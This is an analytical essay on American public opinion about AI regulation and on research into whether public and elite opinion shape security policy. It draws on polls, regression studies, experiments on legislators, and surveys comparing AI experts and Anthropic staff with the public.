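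Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment" was the most popular statement, with 60% of voters agreeing. 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", 38% with a statement about faster scientific progress by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 35% with one by David Sacks about helping American companies win. The least popular was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

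Removing the names stopped people from judging the speaker, so the results measure the appeal of the words and can't show whether the Pope is more persuasive than Andreessen. The Pope's words are also easier to agree with. Few people object to moral discernment, whereas Andreessen ranks AI with electricity and dismisses the idea that people should fear it.

The same survey did include a randomised experiment, but it tested candidates' positions. Toscano and Stone told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. They asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters.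 Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but those in the six states that the Institute surveyed in depth viewed them more negatively.

Toscano and Stone rightly warn against taking such reports literally. The question encourages people to say that a single issue would change their vote, but in November they would also be thinking about prices and immigration. Random assignment makes the ranking of the three positions more trustworthy than the size of any shift.

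In a May 2026 poll, ARI, the group that advocates AI safeguards, told 750 Republican voters that Trump was "considering a plan" to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before release. Of these voters, 76% supported the plan. All of them saw Trump's name, so the poll can't show how much of the support was due to him.

Other answers in the poll suggest that Trump's name added little support. In questions that didn't mention him, ARI found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing, 81% would let the government delay the release of a dangerous system, and about 85% supported outside audits. These questions came after the ones about Trump, so some respondents may still have had him in mind.

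ARI also asked respondents to choose between two members of Trump's circle. Only 12% sided with Sacks, who was quoted as wanting to "let the private sector cook", while 71% sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was quoted as promising to keep things safe. Respondents may have been choosing between the officials, but more likely they were choosing between a piece of slang and a promise of safety. Still, the result shows that Republican leaders offered their voters more than one position, and a cue from any one leader should be weakest in that situation.

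### What people think after hearing both sides

Party cues matter partly because most people know little about the policies in question. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to measure what people would think if they knew more. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults from opt-in panels took a survey of about 20 minutes. They read a briefing on AI and then considered several proposals. For most of these, they read arguments for and against in turn and rated how convincing each one was before saying whether they favoured the proposal.

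According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts on each side of the debate reviewed the material to check that the briefing was balanced and the arguments were the strongest available. The table compares the results with those of a similar survey in March 2024.

| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Independents, 2025 |
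|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI before it makes important decisions about people | 81% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Let the government audit such AI once it is in use | 77% | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained it | 72% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Label deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) | 83% | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
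| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 81% | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

Respondents found most arguments convincing, including those they ended up rejecting. The first argument for testing convinced 83%, and 60% found the reply convincing that government should act only when there is clear evidence of a problem, so at least 43% found both convincing. These respondents may have weighed the two sides fairly, or some may have agreed with whatever they read.

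The survey can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind, because the Program didn't ask about the proposals beforehand or withhold the briefing from a random half of the sample. The briefing may have had little effect, since the Tech.co poll, which gave no briefing, found large majorities of both parties in favour of mandatory safety tests. However, that poll's question covered a broader range of AI.

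A more basic objection is that an informed sample no longer represents the public. Even if the 1,202 people resembled other Americans when they started, by the end they had read ten arguments about testing that most voters will never see. Their answers are a poor guide to what voters think now and an even poorer guide to how they will vote. They also don't predict how opinion would change in a real debate. The Program presented its arguments without party labels, but in a real debate party leaders tell supporters what to think, one side may have more money, and people skip arguments they dislike.

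The method is still useful because officials sometimes dismiss polls on the grounds that the public hasn't considered the costs of regulation. These respondents had read about higher prices, slower innovation and excessive government power, and about four in five still wanted testing, so officials would need a different reason to reject that result.

China might be one such reason, because none of the five arguments against testing mentioned it. The question about autonomous weapons came closer to raising it. Respondents read that countries refusing to join a treaty would gain an advantage and that the United States should not "tie our arm behind our back". Although 65% of Republicans found this argument convincing, 75% favoured the treaty. Gallup found that most Americans supported developing autonomous weapons if other nations did so first. Many people may want such weapons if rivals have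 them but prefer an agreement that no country will have them.

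## Studies of whether public opinion changes foreign policy

Party leaders can change voters' minds, at least within a survey, but researchers have more trouble showing that voters change what leaders do, because nobody can randomly assign public opinion to a country. They have compared many past decisions statistically and, more recently, run experiments on legislators. The best-known statistical work finds that the public has little influence on foreign policy, while the experiments find that legislators will move towards the public's position when they know what it is. These findings can both be right if the public has a lot of influence on a few issues and almost none on the rest.

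### Why agreement is not influence

If Congress raises military spending after voters come to favour it, Congress may be responding to voters. But the president may have persuaded voters first, or a foreign invasion may have alarmed both voters and Congress.

SMU's *Colin Powell Fellowship*, a student's summary of a talk by the political scientists Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia, reports that policies tend to match the public's beliefs and treats this as support for the view that the public influences elites. But the two would also match if elites led the public. According to the talk, a government could do this by first obtaining approval from international organisations, which raises public support for military action, and then pointing to that support.

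Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, whose archive of poll questions showed how stable opinion was, also found that opinion changed in response to international events before policy did, according to Aldrich and colleagues. This order is slight evidence that opinion influences policy, since people are unlikely to have simply been getting used to policies already in place. But a president could still have changed opinion by campaigning for a policy before adopting it, or an event could have changed both opinion and policy, with policy changing more slowly.

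### Business, experts, labour and the public

Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, compared several possible influences together, whereas earlier research had often studied them one at a time. They used surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations ran every four years from 1974 to 2002. The Council asked the general public and foreign policy leaders many of the same questions. The leaders included government officials, business leaders, labour leaders and experts.

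For each question, the researchers tried to predict the share of officials who favoured a policy from the shares in the other groups:

officials = c + w₁ × business + w₂ × experts + w₃ × labour + w₄ × public

Each weight (w) estimates how many points officials' support rises when one group's support rises by a point and the other groups' support stays the same. Internationally oriented business leaders had the largest and most consistent weight, followed by experts. Labour had a smaller but significant weight. The public had considerably less effect than these groups, except under certain conditions.

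The ranking was broadly the same for economic, military and diplomatic issues, with some differences between the House, the Senate and the executive branch. It also held when Jacobs and Page related officials' views to what each group had thought in an earlier survey. This helps to check whether officials were influencing the groups instead, since the views officials held in 1990 can't have caused the opinions business leaders held in 1986. But officials could still have influenced those opinions if they had been making the same case to business since 1982.

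A study like this needs cases where officials and the public disagree, and there were many. In their later working paper, Page and Jacobs compared the two groups' answers to 1,153 questions from the same surveys. Officials and the public differed by at least ten points on 73% of the questions, and on 26%, or about 300, a majority of officials opposed a majority of the public. The Council interviewed only about 78 officials in each survey, so some of the smaller gaps must be sampling error. But even if the two groups had agreed exactly, samples of that size would have produced a ten-point gap on no more than about 8% of questions.

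A more serious limitation is that the study explains what officials told an interviewer, not what the government did. A senator who privately favours a trade agreement but votes against it for fear of voters would count as unmoved by public opinion. Page and Jacobs answer that officials' responses usually matched the positions of their institutions. The officials in the Council's sample were also more often mid-level bureaucrats and members of Congress than senior officials in the White House and the Defense Department. Bureaucrats aren't elected, so a sample with many of them may understate how much the public matters to elected politicians.

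### How the estimates could mislead

Business leaders and experts often agree with each other, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. If the views of two groups have a correlation of r, the margin of error on each weight grows by a factor of

1/√(1 − r²)

If the views of business and experts have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each group's estimated influence is 2.3 times as large as it would be if their views were unrelated. A ranking that puts business slightly ahead of experts is therefore less certain than one that puts both well ahead of the public.

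Measurement error can do more damage, because it moves credit from one group to another. Suppose that only experts influence officials and have a true weight of 1, while business leaders have no influence but hold similar views. If the survey measures business opinion perfectly and expert opinion with reliability k, and all opinions vary equally, the regression will give business a false weight of

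r(1 − k)/(1 − kr²)

With a correlation (r) of 0.8 and a reliability (k) of 0.7, business gets a weight of 0.43 and experts 0.46. A researcher would conclude that the two groups were about equally powerful.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the weak result for the public. The Council interviewed far more ordinary Americans than business leaders, so it should, if anything, have led the study to attribute some of elites' influence to the public. A better objection is that national opinion is the wrong measure. Members of Congress care about opinion in their own districts, especially among people who might change their vote over the issue. A survey that counts every adult equally would miss those voters' influence.

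Unmeasured causes could also bias the results. Officials, executives and experts read the same newspapers, attend the same meetings and sometimes move into each other's jobs. If all three groups change their minds because of the same intelligence leak or conference, the regression will show business and experts influencing officials even though neither did.

A group can also influence policy indirectly, through another group whose views the regression holds constant. Jacobs and Page acknowledge that business may influence the experts, in which case their estimate of business influence is too low. *Corporate political power and US foreign policy, 1981–2002* proposes that this happens through a "policy-planning network" of foundations, think tanks and discussion groups in which corporations predominate, and examines the Council on Foreign Relations as a leading case. The estimate for the public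 may also be too low. If experts drop an idea because they know voters would never accept it, the regression counts this as the experts' influence.

### The rich, the middle class and 1,779 policy questions

The most famous study of unequal influence, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), covers policy in general. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in national policy. They measured outcomes rather than officials' opinions, by checking whether the government adopted each change within four years. They also estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against each change.

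The table gives the estimated rise in the chance of adoption, in percentage points, as each group's support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

| Group | Considered alone | Holding the other two constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income Americans | 64 | 3 |
| Affluent Americans | 81 | 76 |
| Interest groups | 59 | 56 |

The middle class appears to have a strong influence on policy when its preferences are analyzed alone. That influence almost disappears when the analysis also includes the preferences of the affluent, which suggests that the middle class mostly got what it wanted when richer people wanted it too. However, all three groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so whether a policy passed depended mostly on other factors.

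Critics replied that the preferences of the rich and the middle class are too similar, with a correlation of 0.78, to separate the two groups' influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points, so the result is compatible with either equal influence or a modest advantage for the rich. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the original method could greatly underestimate the middle class's influence.

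Gilens and Page answer part of this criticism well. A group that wins only when a stronger group agrees with it has no power of its own, however often it wins. Counting majorities also discards information, because it treats a policy that 51% of the rich and 49% of the middle class support as a dispute between them. But the critics are right about the data. The figure of 3 in the table is much less certain than its fame suggests, and a poor basis for saying that ordinary citizens have no influence.

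The study is even weaker evidence about security policy. Most of its 1,779 questions concern domestic matters such as taxes and welfare, and its main estimate combines them with foreign policy. Its affluent group is also not limited to elites such as officials, experts or chief executives. A dentist, for example, may be at the 90th percentile of income but have no more influence over arms exports than anyone else. Jacobs and Page's study has smaller and less random samples, but it is more relevant to AI chips or military AI because it covers such elites and foreign policy.

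### Who moves first

Tracking opinion over time can show whether elites' views change before the public's. Cunningham and Moore (1997), in *Elite and Mass Foreign Policy Opinions*, pooled measures of both groups' opinions on foreign policy from 1974 to 1994 and tested whether elites shaped mass opinion or the reverse. They found influence in both directions and concluded that the two theories were "intertwined" and not rivals.

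This is plausible, but two-way influence is difficult to establish. If elites and the public affect each other, many combinations of the two effects could produce the same correlation. To separate the effects, researchers need something that changes one group's views but not the other's, such as a wave of retirements among officials. The timing of opinion changes is of limited help because the Chicago Council's paired surveys came four years apart. If one group followed the other within six months, the surveys would show both moving together.

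The result is compatible with Page and Jacobs' finding that the gaps between officials and the public did not narrow over nearly 30 years. Two groups' levels of support for a policy can rise and fall together while staying 20 points apart. Public opinion may therefore influence the direction in which officials move and still leave them far from what the public wants.

Military spending provides better evidence of public influence, because the government sets a figure every year and pollsters have long asked whether it should be higher or lower. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett (1992) found that changes in American military spending consistently followed changes in public opinion, though Soviet military spending had a larger effect than opinion did. They found no sign that American spending systematically moved opinion, which counts against the idea that the government was manufacturing support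 for its budgets.

Larry Bartels (1991) compared how members of Congress voted on military spending in 1981. They all faced the same Soviet Union and the same new president, so national events can't explain why some voted for more spending than others. Members whose constituents wanted a larger increase tended to vote for one, and Bartels estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, or about 10%, to the following year's military budget. Some members may have persuaded their constituents to support more spending, but few could have created the national demand for a build-up.

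Bartels studied only one subject, in an unusual year when many voters wanted a change and Congress had to vote on it. Nearly three decades later, Pomirchy and Schonfeld (2019) wrote in *Does Responsiveness Stop at the Water's Edge?* that no existing study had systematically compared constituents' preferences with House votes on foreign policy.

### Experiments on legislators

An experiment avoids reverse causation by telling different legislators different things about public opinion. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, did this with current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. They found contact details for 288 people who had served since 1996, and 87 of them answered (*Supplementary Information*).

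Each legislator read that ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages, and that some had escaped back across the border. In the scenario, the government was considering an attack on their bases, and the security establishment was divided, with one side stressing deterrence and the other the risk of a wider war. The researchers then told a random half of the legislators that the public strongly supported an attack, and the other half that it strongly opposed one. In both versions, more than 75% of voters held the stated view, the media were covering the story extensively, and citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives.

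Legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. They also believed that a government that defied the public would suffer serious political damage. The experiment provides strong evidence that public opinion caused the difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 87 participants were divided between two versions of the experiment, which gives a margin of error of about 21 points on a difference in support, so it could reliably detect only a large effect.

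Only 24% of the respondents had been elected to the Knesset sitting at the time. Former members had no seat to lose, so the effect may be larger among politicians who have one. On the other hand, the answers were confidential and no lives depended on them. Members of left-wing parties made up 40% of the sample but only 26% of those eligible.

The scenario was close to the best case for public influence, because opinion was lopsided, visible and vocal, and the experts were evenly split. Legislators might have reacted quite differently if they had learned that 55% of voters leaned towards one side while every general took the other.

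Voters can also affect policy by choosing different legislators. To test this, Tomz and colleagues asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between invented parties or candidates with randomly varied traits. Security policy mattered as much to their choices as economic or religious policy, and far more than gender, race or experience. But Israeli respondents had to mark whether the two parties differed on each trait before choosing, so they could not overlook security. In a real election, many voters never learn where the candidates stand on security, and parties have said little about where they stand on AI.

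Chu and Recchia (2022) ran a comparable experiment on members of the British Parliament. They told some members what the British public thought about keeping a military presence in the South China Sea, and those members' preferences shifted towards the public's. Most voters gave the issue little thought, so it was a harder test of public opinion's influence than an attack on Israeli soil. The result suggests that some politicians give weight to public opinion even when they have little reason to fear punishment for ignoring it.

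Public opinion seems to matter even for nuclear weapons, where experts and secrecy should matter most. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) varied public support for a nuclear strike in scenarios they gave to British parliamentarians and to American and British government employees in policy roles. High public support notably increased participants' willingness to use nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. The effect was weaker when the strike was retaliation for a nuclear attack.

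In DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, Sukin explains this by saying that strategy and doctrine may dominate once someone has broken the taboo on nuclear use. She also says the public cannot act as a constraint in those situations, but finding that public opinion has a weaker effect doesn't support so strong a claim. The result for first use is troubling for a different reason. People who want the public to have more influence over security policy often assume that it will restrain leaders, but here public support made officials more willing to use nuclear weapons first.

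All these experiments also gave politicians a clear and supposedly accurate report of public opinion. In office, politicians have to guess what the public thinks, often wrongly, and they also have to consider party leaders, colleagues and rivals. On 29 August 2013, the House of Commons voted down British military action in Syria, the first defeat of a prime minister on a matter of war and peace since 1782. Polls had shown that most of the British public opposed strikes, but Kaarbo and Kenealy, who studied leaders' statements and the debate, concluded in *No, prime minister* that politics within the parties and the quality of party leadership mattered most. Public opposition may have made it easier for members to rebel, but it was not enough to explain which of them did.

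### When the public constrains security policy

The statistical studies and the experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a pooled regression estimates the average effect across issues. Suppose public opinion changes officials' support by 20 points on one issue in ten and has no effect on the other nine. The average effect is then two points, which Jacobs and Page could easily have missed. Their result is good evidence that officials don't follow the public on the typical foreign policy question, but weak evidence about the few questions that voters care about most.

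Elites therefore probably do dominate most security policy decisions, in the sense that officials' views follow those of business leaders and experts more closely than the public's. But officials cannot safely ignore a large and angry majority. Elite dominance also doesn't explain which elites win when they disagree. In the Israeli scenario, public opinion had its effect when a divided security establishment left the decision open.

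Public influence seems most likely when people care about the issue and show it, when experts disagree, and when elected politicians have to vote. The American military build-up of 1981 met at least the first and last of these conditions. There is little evidence for each condition on its own, because no study has varied them one at a time. A researcher could test them separately fairly easily by repeating the Israeli experiment with a united military in one version and a silent public in another.

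By these standards, the public is more likely to influence a law on safety tests for AI models than controls on chip exports, because Congress would have to vote on the law and both experts and company heads are divided. But the public has not yet applied the kind of pressure described to the Israeli legislators, who heard about demonstrations and letters as well as a poll. Most Americans who want AI regulated have so far only said so in polls.

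## Surveys that put the same questions to elites and the public

Politicians' misjudgements of public opinion matter most when their own views differ from the public's. Researchers can study both by putting the same questions to elites and to ordinary adults. In foreign policy, they have found some very wide gaps between elite and public preferences, although recent work suggests that scholars exaggerate the typical gap. They have also found that foreign policy elites are surprisingly bad at guessing what Americans think. The comparable surveys on AI cover scientists and company staff, few of whom make security policy.

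### Who the Chicago Council surveys

The longest-running paired surveys come from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, whose early data Jacobs and Page used. Since the 1970s it has surveyed the public alongside "foreign policy opinion leaders", who work in the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups (including business, unions, charities and religious bodies). Many of these leaders have never held government office, though some are former ambassadors or deputy national security advisers.

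Nobody keeps a register of opinion leaders, so researchers have to assemble one. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) did so in 2018, as they describe in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*. They took most names from a commercial directory, choosing people by job title and field, then added academics from 35 institutions and officers of large unions. They also added the heads of Catholic archdioceses by hand because their list of religious leaders had too few Catholics. They emailed the resulting 6,335 people up to five times, and 588 (about 9%) took part.

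YouGov supplied the public sample of 1,000 adults, which the researchers could weight to match the census. They had no comparable benchmark for opinion leaders, so they can't tell whether the 588 who responded resemble the thousands who did not answer the emails. People who value international engagement may be more likely to answer an invitation from the Chicago Council. If so, the elite sample is more internationalist than the foreign policy establishment.

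The elite average also depends on the mix of jobs in the sample. Congressional aides made up a quarter of the 2018 mailing list, think-tank experts about a fifth and executive branch officials less than a tenth. If 80% of think-tank experts and 50% of aides favoured a policy, a sample with equal numbers of each would show 65% support, and one with two aides for every expert would show 60%, even though opinions within each group were the same. The mix in the Council's samples has varied. Its 2004 survey included 100 members of Congress or their senior staff, the 2018 list included congressional aides but no members, and the 2014 survey added 533 military personnel.

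The two surveys don't always run at the same time, either. In 2018 YouGov finished its interviews on 1 August, while opinion leaders could answer until 23 October. A difference of a few points between elites and the public could therefore come from the news, the mailing list or chance.

No plausible change in the mix of leaders would close the widest gaps. In the Council's 2002 surveys, 60% of the public but only 14% of leaders saw immigration as a critical threat to the country's vital interests. On most questions, though, the two groups at least lean the same way, as Page and Jacobs' comparison of officials and the public showed.

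### How large the typical gap is

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 treatments from experiments run on both elites and ordinary people, and analysed 12 waves of paired foreign policy surveys covering 43 years. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. He also found that many gaps in opinion come from basic differences in the groups' makeup, such as education, rather than from elites' expertise in foreign policy.

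The experiments measure how people react to new information rather than what they want. In one experiment in the 2018 surveys, Kertzer and his colleagues had opinion leaders and members of the public read that an African country had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians. The researchers told a random half of each group that NATO supported military action to push the invaders out, and the other half that NATO opposed it. Everyone then said whether the United States should send its own forces.

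Public support for sending forces was 19 points higher when NATO backed the mission. The effect on leaders was not significantly different. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects is about ten points, so leaders could be somewhat more or less sensitive to NATO's position than the public. But the two groups evidently don't think about such a crisis wholly differently. They supported the mission about equally when NATO backed it, and leaders were less willing to fight than the public when NATO opposed it.

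The finding about who elites are is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of people with a postgraduate degree and 50% of everyone else favour a trade agreement, whatever their job. If 90% of elites and 10% of the public have such a degree, then

elite support = 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%

public support = 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 53%

The preference gap is 24 points, even though holding an elite job has no effect on anyone's opinion. A researcher who compared elites only with equally educated members of the public would find no gap.

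A comparison that holds education constant may also remove part of the effect of expertise, because many foreign policy experts acquired their expertise through a postgraduate degree. The finding that ordinary lawyers and engineers often agree with the experts is still useful, because it makes elite opinion harder to defend as the product of special knowledge.

Scholars who see a lasting disconnect are asking a different question from Kertzer's. Page and Jacobs asked whether officials share the public's goals, and found persistent gaps. A citizen who wants less immigration still faces officials who disagree, even if their education explains why. Kertzer's result is mostly relevant to how the gap could be closed. Publishing more information might narrow it if elites disagreed with the public because they had read classified briefings. If they disagree because they come from a narrow section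 of society, a government would have to recruit differently.

Both sides can therefore be largely right, because the typical gap is smaller than many scholars have assumed, but a minority of issues still have large gaps that last for decades. The average across hundreds of foreign policy questions is a poor guide to any single new issue, including AI.

### How well elites know the public

Since 2004 the Council has asked opinion leaders to estimate what share of Americans hold particular views. Kertzer and colleagues compared these estimates with the public's answers to 24 questions. They used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 leaders and 13,687 adults. Leaders were about right on only one question, which asked about using troops to protect the oil supply.

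In nearly all the other mistakes, leaders thought the public was more isolationist than it was, meaning less willing to trade, work with allies or take on burdens abroad.

| What the public was asked | Year | Leaders' usual mistake | Leaders who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether international trade is good for the US economy | 2018 and 2020 | Estimate too low | 95–99% |
| Whether to join the International Criminal Court | 2004 | Estimate too low | 80% |
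| Whether to reduce the US commitment to NATO | 2020 | Estimate too high | 91% |
| Whether low prices matter more than buying from friendly countries | 2022 | Estimate too high | 97% |

If leaders' errors had been random, about half of their estimates would have been too high and half too low. The percentages don't show the size of the errors, because an estimate one point too low counts the same as one 40 points too low. The 2004 estimates were also crude, because leaders picked from five broad ranges, such as "more than 60%" in favour, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The results are similar without those questions.

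Across all 24 questions, the correlation between leaders' average estimates and the public's actual views was only 0.06, compared with 0.58 to 0.97 in four studies of mostly domestic issues. The low correlation may partly be another measure of leaders' one-sided errors. If leaders underestimate support for popular internationalist policies and overestimate support for unpopular isolationist ones, their estimates for the two kinds of policy end up close together, which lowers the correlation. They might still rank policies of the same kind fairly well.

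### Projection and stereotypes

Research on domestic politics has usually found that politicians project, assuming that voters agree with them more than they do. Foreign policy elites make the opposite mistake. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) set out an explanation in an earlier draft of the same article, based on a theory by the psychologist Daniel Ames. People project their own views onto groups they think resemble them, and fall back on stereotypes for groups they think are different. For one leader's estimate of public support,

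estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype + random error

D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the leader thinks the public is to him or her. A leader with D = 1 projects completely, and one with D = 0 relies entirely on the stereotype.

Suppose D is 0.2, the leaders' own support for a policy averages 80%, and their stereotype is that 30% of the public supports it. Ignoring random error, their average estimate is

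0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40%

If 60% of the public supports the policy, the leaders' estimate of public support is 20 points too low. They think the gap between their own support and the public's is 40 points, but it is 20.

The same numbers show how to tell the two habits apart. The full model counts each leader's own view as 100 for supporters and 0 for opponents, so supporters would estimate 44% and opponents 24%, both too low. If leaders mainly projected their own views onto the public, supporters' estimates would be too high and opponents' too low. The surveys match the full model's pattern. Even leaders who favoured an internationalist policy underestimated its popularity, and even those who opposed an isolationist policy overestimated support for it.

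These hypothetical leaders would be more accurate if they projected a little more, because their own view (80) is closer to the truth (60) than their stereotype (30) is. They would be exactly right at D = 0.6. Projection is a mistake in principle, but it does less harm when elites and the public largely agree.

The real value of D appears to be low. Comparing answers to the same questions, the researchers estimated that a policy's supporters thought public support was about ten points higher than its opponents did. This difference is D in the equation, so D would be about 0.1 if both groups have the same stereotype of the public, which they may not. The same statistical model implies that a typical opponent overestimated support for isolationist policies by about 21 points and underestimated support for a general internationalist policy, such as taking an active part in world affairs, by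 about 27.

### Whether the errors are real

In the NATO experiment, both leaders and members of the public underestimated how many Americans would support the intervention, but leaders were further off. Leaders' estimates were 43 points too low when NATO backed the intervention and 28 points too low when NATO opposed it. The public's estimates were about 15 points closer in each case. Leaders also expected NATO's backing to raise public support by only four points, but it raised support by 19.

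No subgroup of the public that the researchers examined had views close to the leaders' estimates, which suggests that leaders weren't simply picturing the voters they hear from most. Leaders with government experience were no more accurate than others, nor were those closer to elections. The most educated leaders made the largest errors, perhaps because they had read the most about American isolationism.

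To test the stereotype directly, the researchers averaged each leader's estimates of how many Americans wanted an active role in the world and how many thought trade was good for the economy. Leaders who gave lower estimates also tended to misjudge public opinion on the intervention by more. Errors were 13 points larger among leaders with a fairly strong isolationist stereotype (one standard deviation above the average) than among those with a fairly mild one (one below) when NATO backed the mission, and 8 points larger when it didn't.

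This evidence has a weakness, since a leader who enters low numbers for everything would appear to hold the stereotype and would also underestimate support for the intervention. But that habit can't explain why leaders guessed too high on isolationist policies. Together, the survey results and the experiment are strong evidence that leaders hold the stereotype.

The low response rate is a harder problem. Kertzer and colleagues found similar errors among all kinds of leaders, so the result probably doesn't depend on having too many academics or too few officials. But that doesn't rule out that, within each group, the busy people who ignored the emails know the public better than those who answered. The current president's closest advisers, who see private polls, may be the least likely to have answered.

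The comparison also treats a poll result as the truth about public opinion. Respondents give up nothing by expressing support in a survey, and many may tell YouGov that they favour an "active part in world affairs" because it sounds responsible. If so, a leader who thinks support is lower may predict polls poorly but still judge well what voters will accept when soldiers die or prices rise.

### What happens when officials misread the public

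Kertzer and colleagues cite two cases in which a belief that the public was isolationist may have affected decisions. Cori Dauber argues that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia after the "Black Hawk Down" battle of 1993 because officials expected the public to turn against the mission. Polls at the time showed that Americans were much more willing to continue than the White House assumed. Richard Sobel finds that fear of public opposition drove President George H. W. Bush's decision not to send peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1992, although polls showed fairly high support for sending them.

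Neither case proves that officials were wrong, because they were predicting how voters would feel after more deaths, and polls taken beforehand could not show whether they were right. But both cases show how an influence gap can be hard to see. If officials acted on what they believed the public wanted, public opinion affected policy, yet the result may have been further from what most people wanted than if officials had ignored opinion.

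Several studies of domestic politics find that American politicians and their staff think the public is more conservative than it is, and attribute this partly to frequent contact with business groups and unusually active constituents. Lobbying can't easily explain the foreign policy results, because companies tend to favour the trade and immigration that leaders think the public dislikes.

Elites could make either kind of error about AI policy. Congressional aides who hear mostly from AI companies might underestimate public support for safety rules, as aides do on some domestic issues. Defence officials might assume that the public cares above all about beating China, or that it is too frightened of technology to accept military AI. These examples are speculation about what officials believe, but a survey could test them at low cost.

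### AI experts and the public

Pew has published the best-known paired survey on AI. In 2024 it asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions, and released the comparison in April 2025. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for or presented at recent AI conferences.

| Answer to Pew, 2024 | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
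| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The public and AI insiders are between 25 and 50 points apart in the first four rows, but two points apart on regulation, which is within the margin of error. Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for 80,000 Hours, described the gap between the two groups as "night and day", which is fair only for the first four rows.

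People can be optimistic about a technology and still want more rules for it. Some experts may expect AI to turn out well partly because they expect governments to act. Others may have in mind specific abuses that they think a law could stop. Assuming that AI experts oppose regulation because they like AI would be the same sort of mistake that the foreign policy leaders made.

Kertzer's argument about who elites are explains some of the gap in optimism, since most AI experts are men and men tend to be more positive about AI. It can't explain the whole gap, because even female experts were about twice as likely as the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (36%, compared with 63% of male experts). Working in AI may give people a better view of its benefits, and people who expect benefits are also more likely to choose the career.

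Pew had no complete list of AI experts to weight its sample against, so its figures describe the experts who answered and may not describe the field. Both surveys also took place under Joe Biden, before Donald Trump returned to office. Democrats and Republicans have since changed their views of the government as a regulator, and experts may have too.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

AI companies are closer to current policy than most conference authors are, since their leaders bargain directly with the president. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by Anthropic of its own employees and a sample of adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of employees expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

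Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said it cut the time for a task by at least three-quarters.

Park (2026) describes the methods in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel and weighted the results to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 staff from every department and didn't weight their answers. Only the public could choose "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who did so, depending on the question, from the percentages. If the same was true of the Nobel question, only about 31% to 34% of all adults surveyed said that AI would be capable of such a discovery by 2030.

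The difference in methods is too small to explain a 52-point gap. But public expectations seem to be rising. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same question in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up from 39%.

The gap in expectations about work is harder to interpret, because the two groups have different jobs. Much of the work at an AI company is writing code and documents, which AI does well, while the national sample includes nurses, drivers and builders. A better comparison would match Anthropic's staff with programmers and office workers at other companies, as Kertzer did when he compared foreign policy elites with similar members of the public.

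One of Sacher and colleagues' results resembles his finding that elites and the public reason alike. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength in both groups. The groups seem to share a rough theory of how AI affects jobs but to disagree about how capable AI will be.

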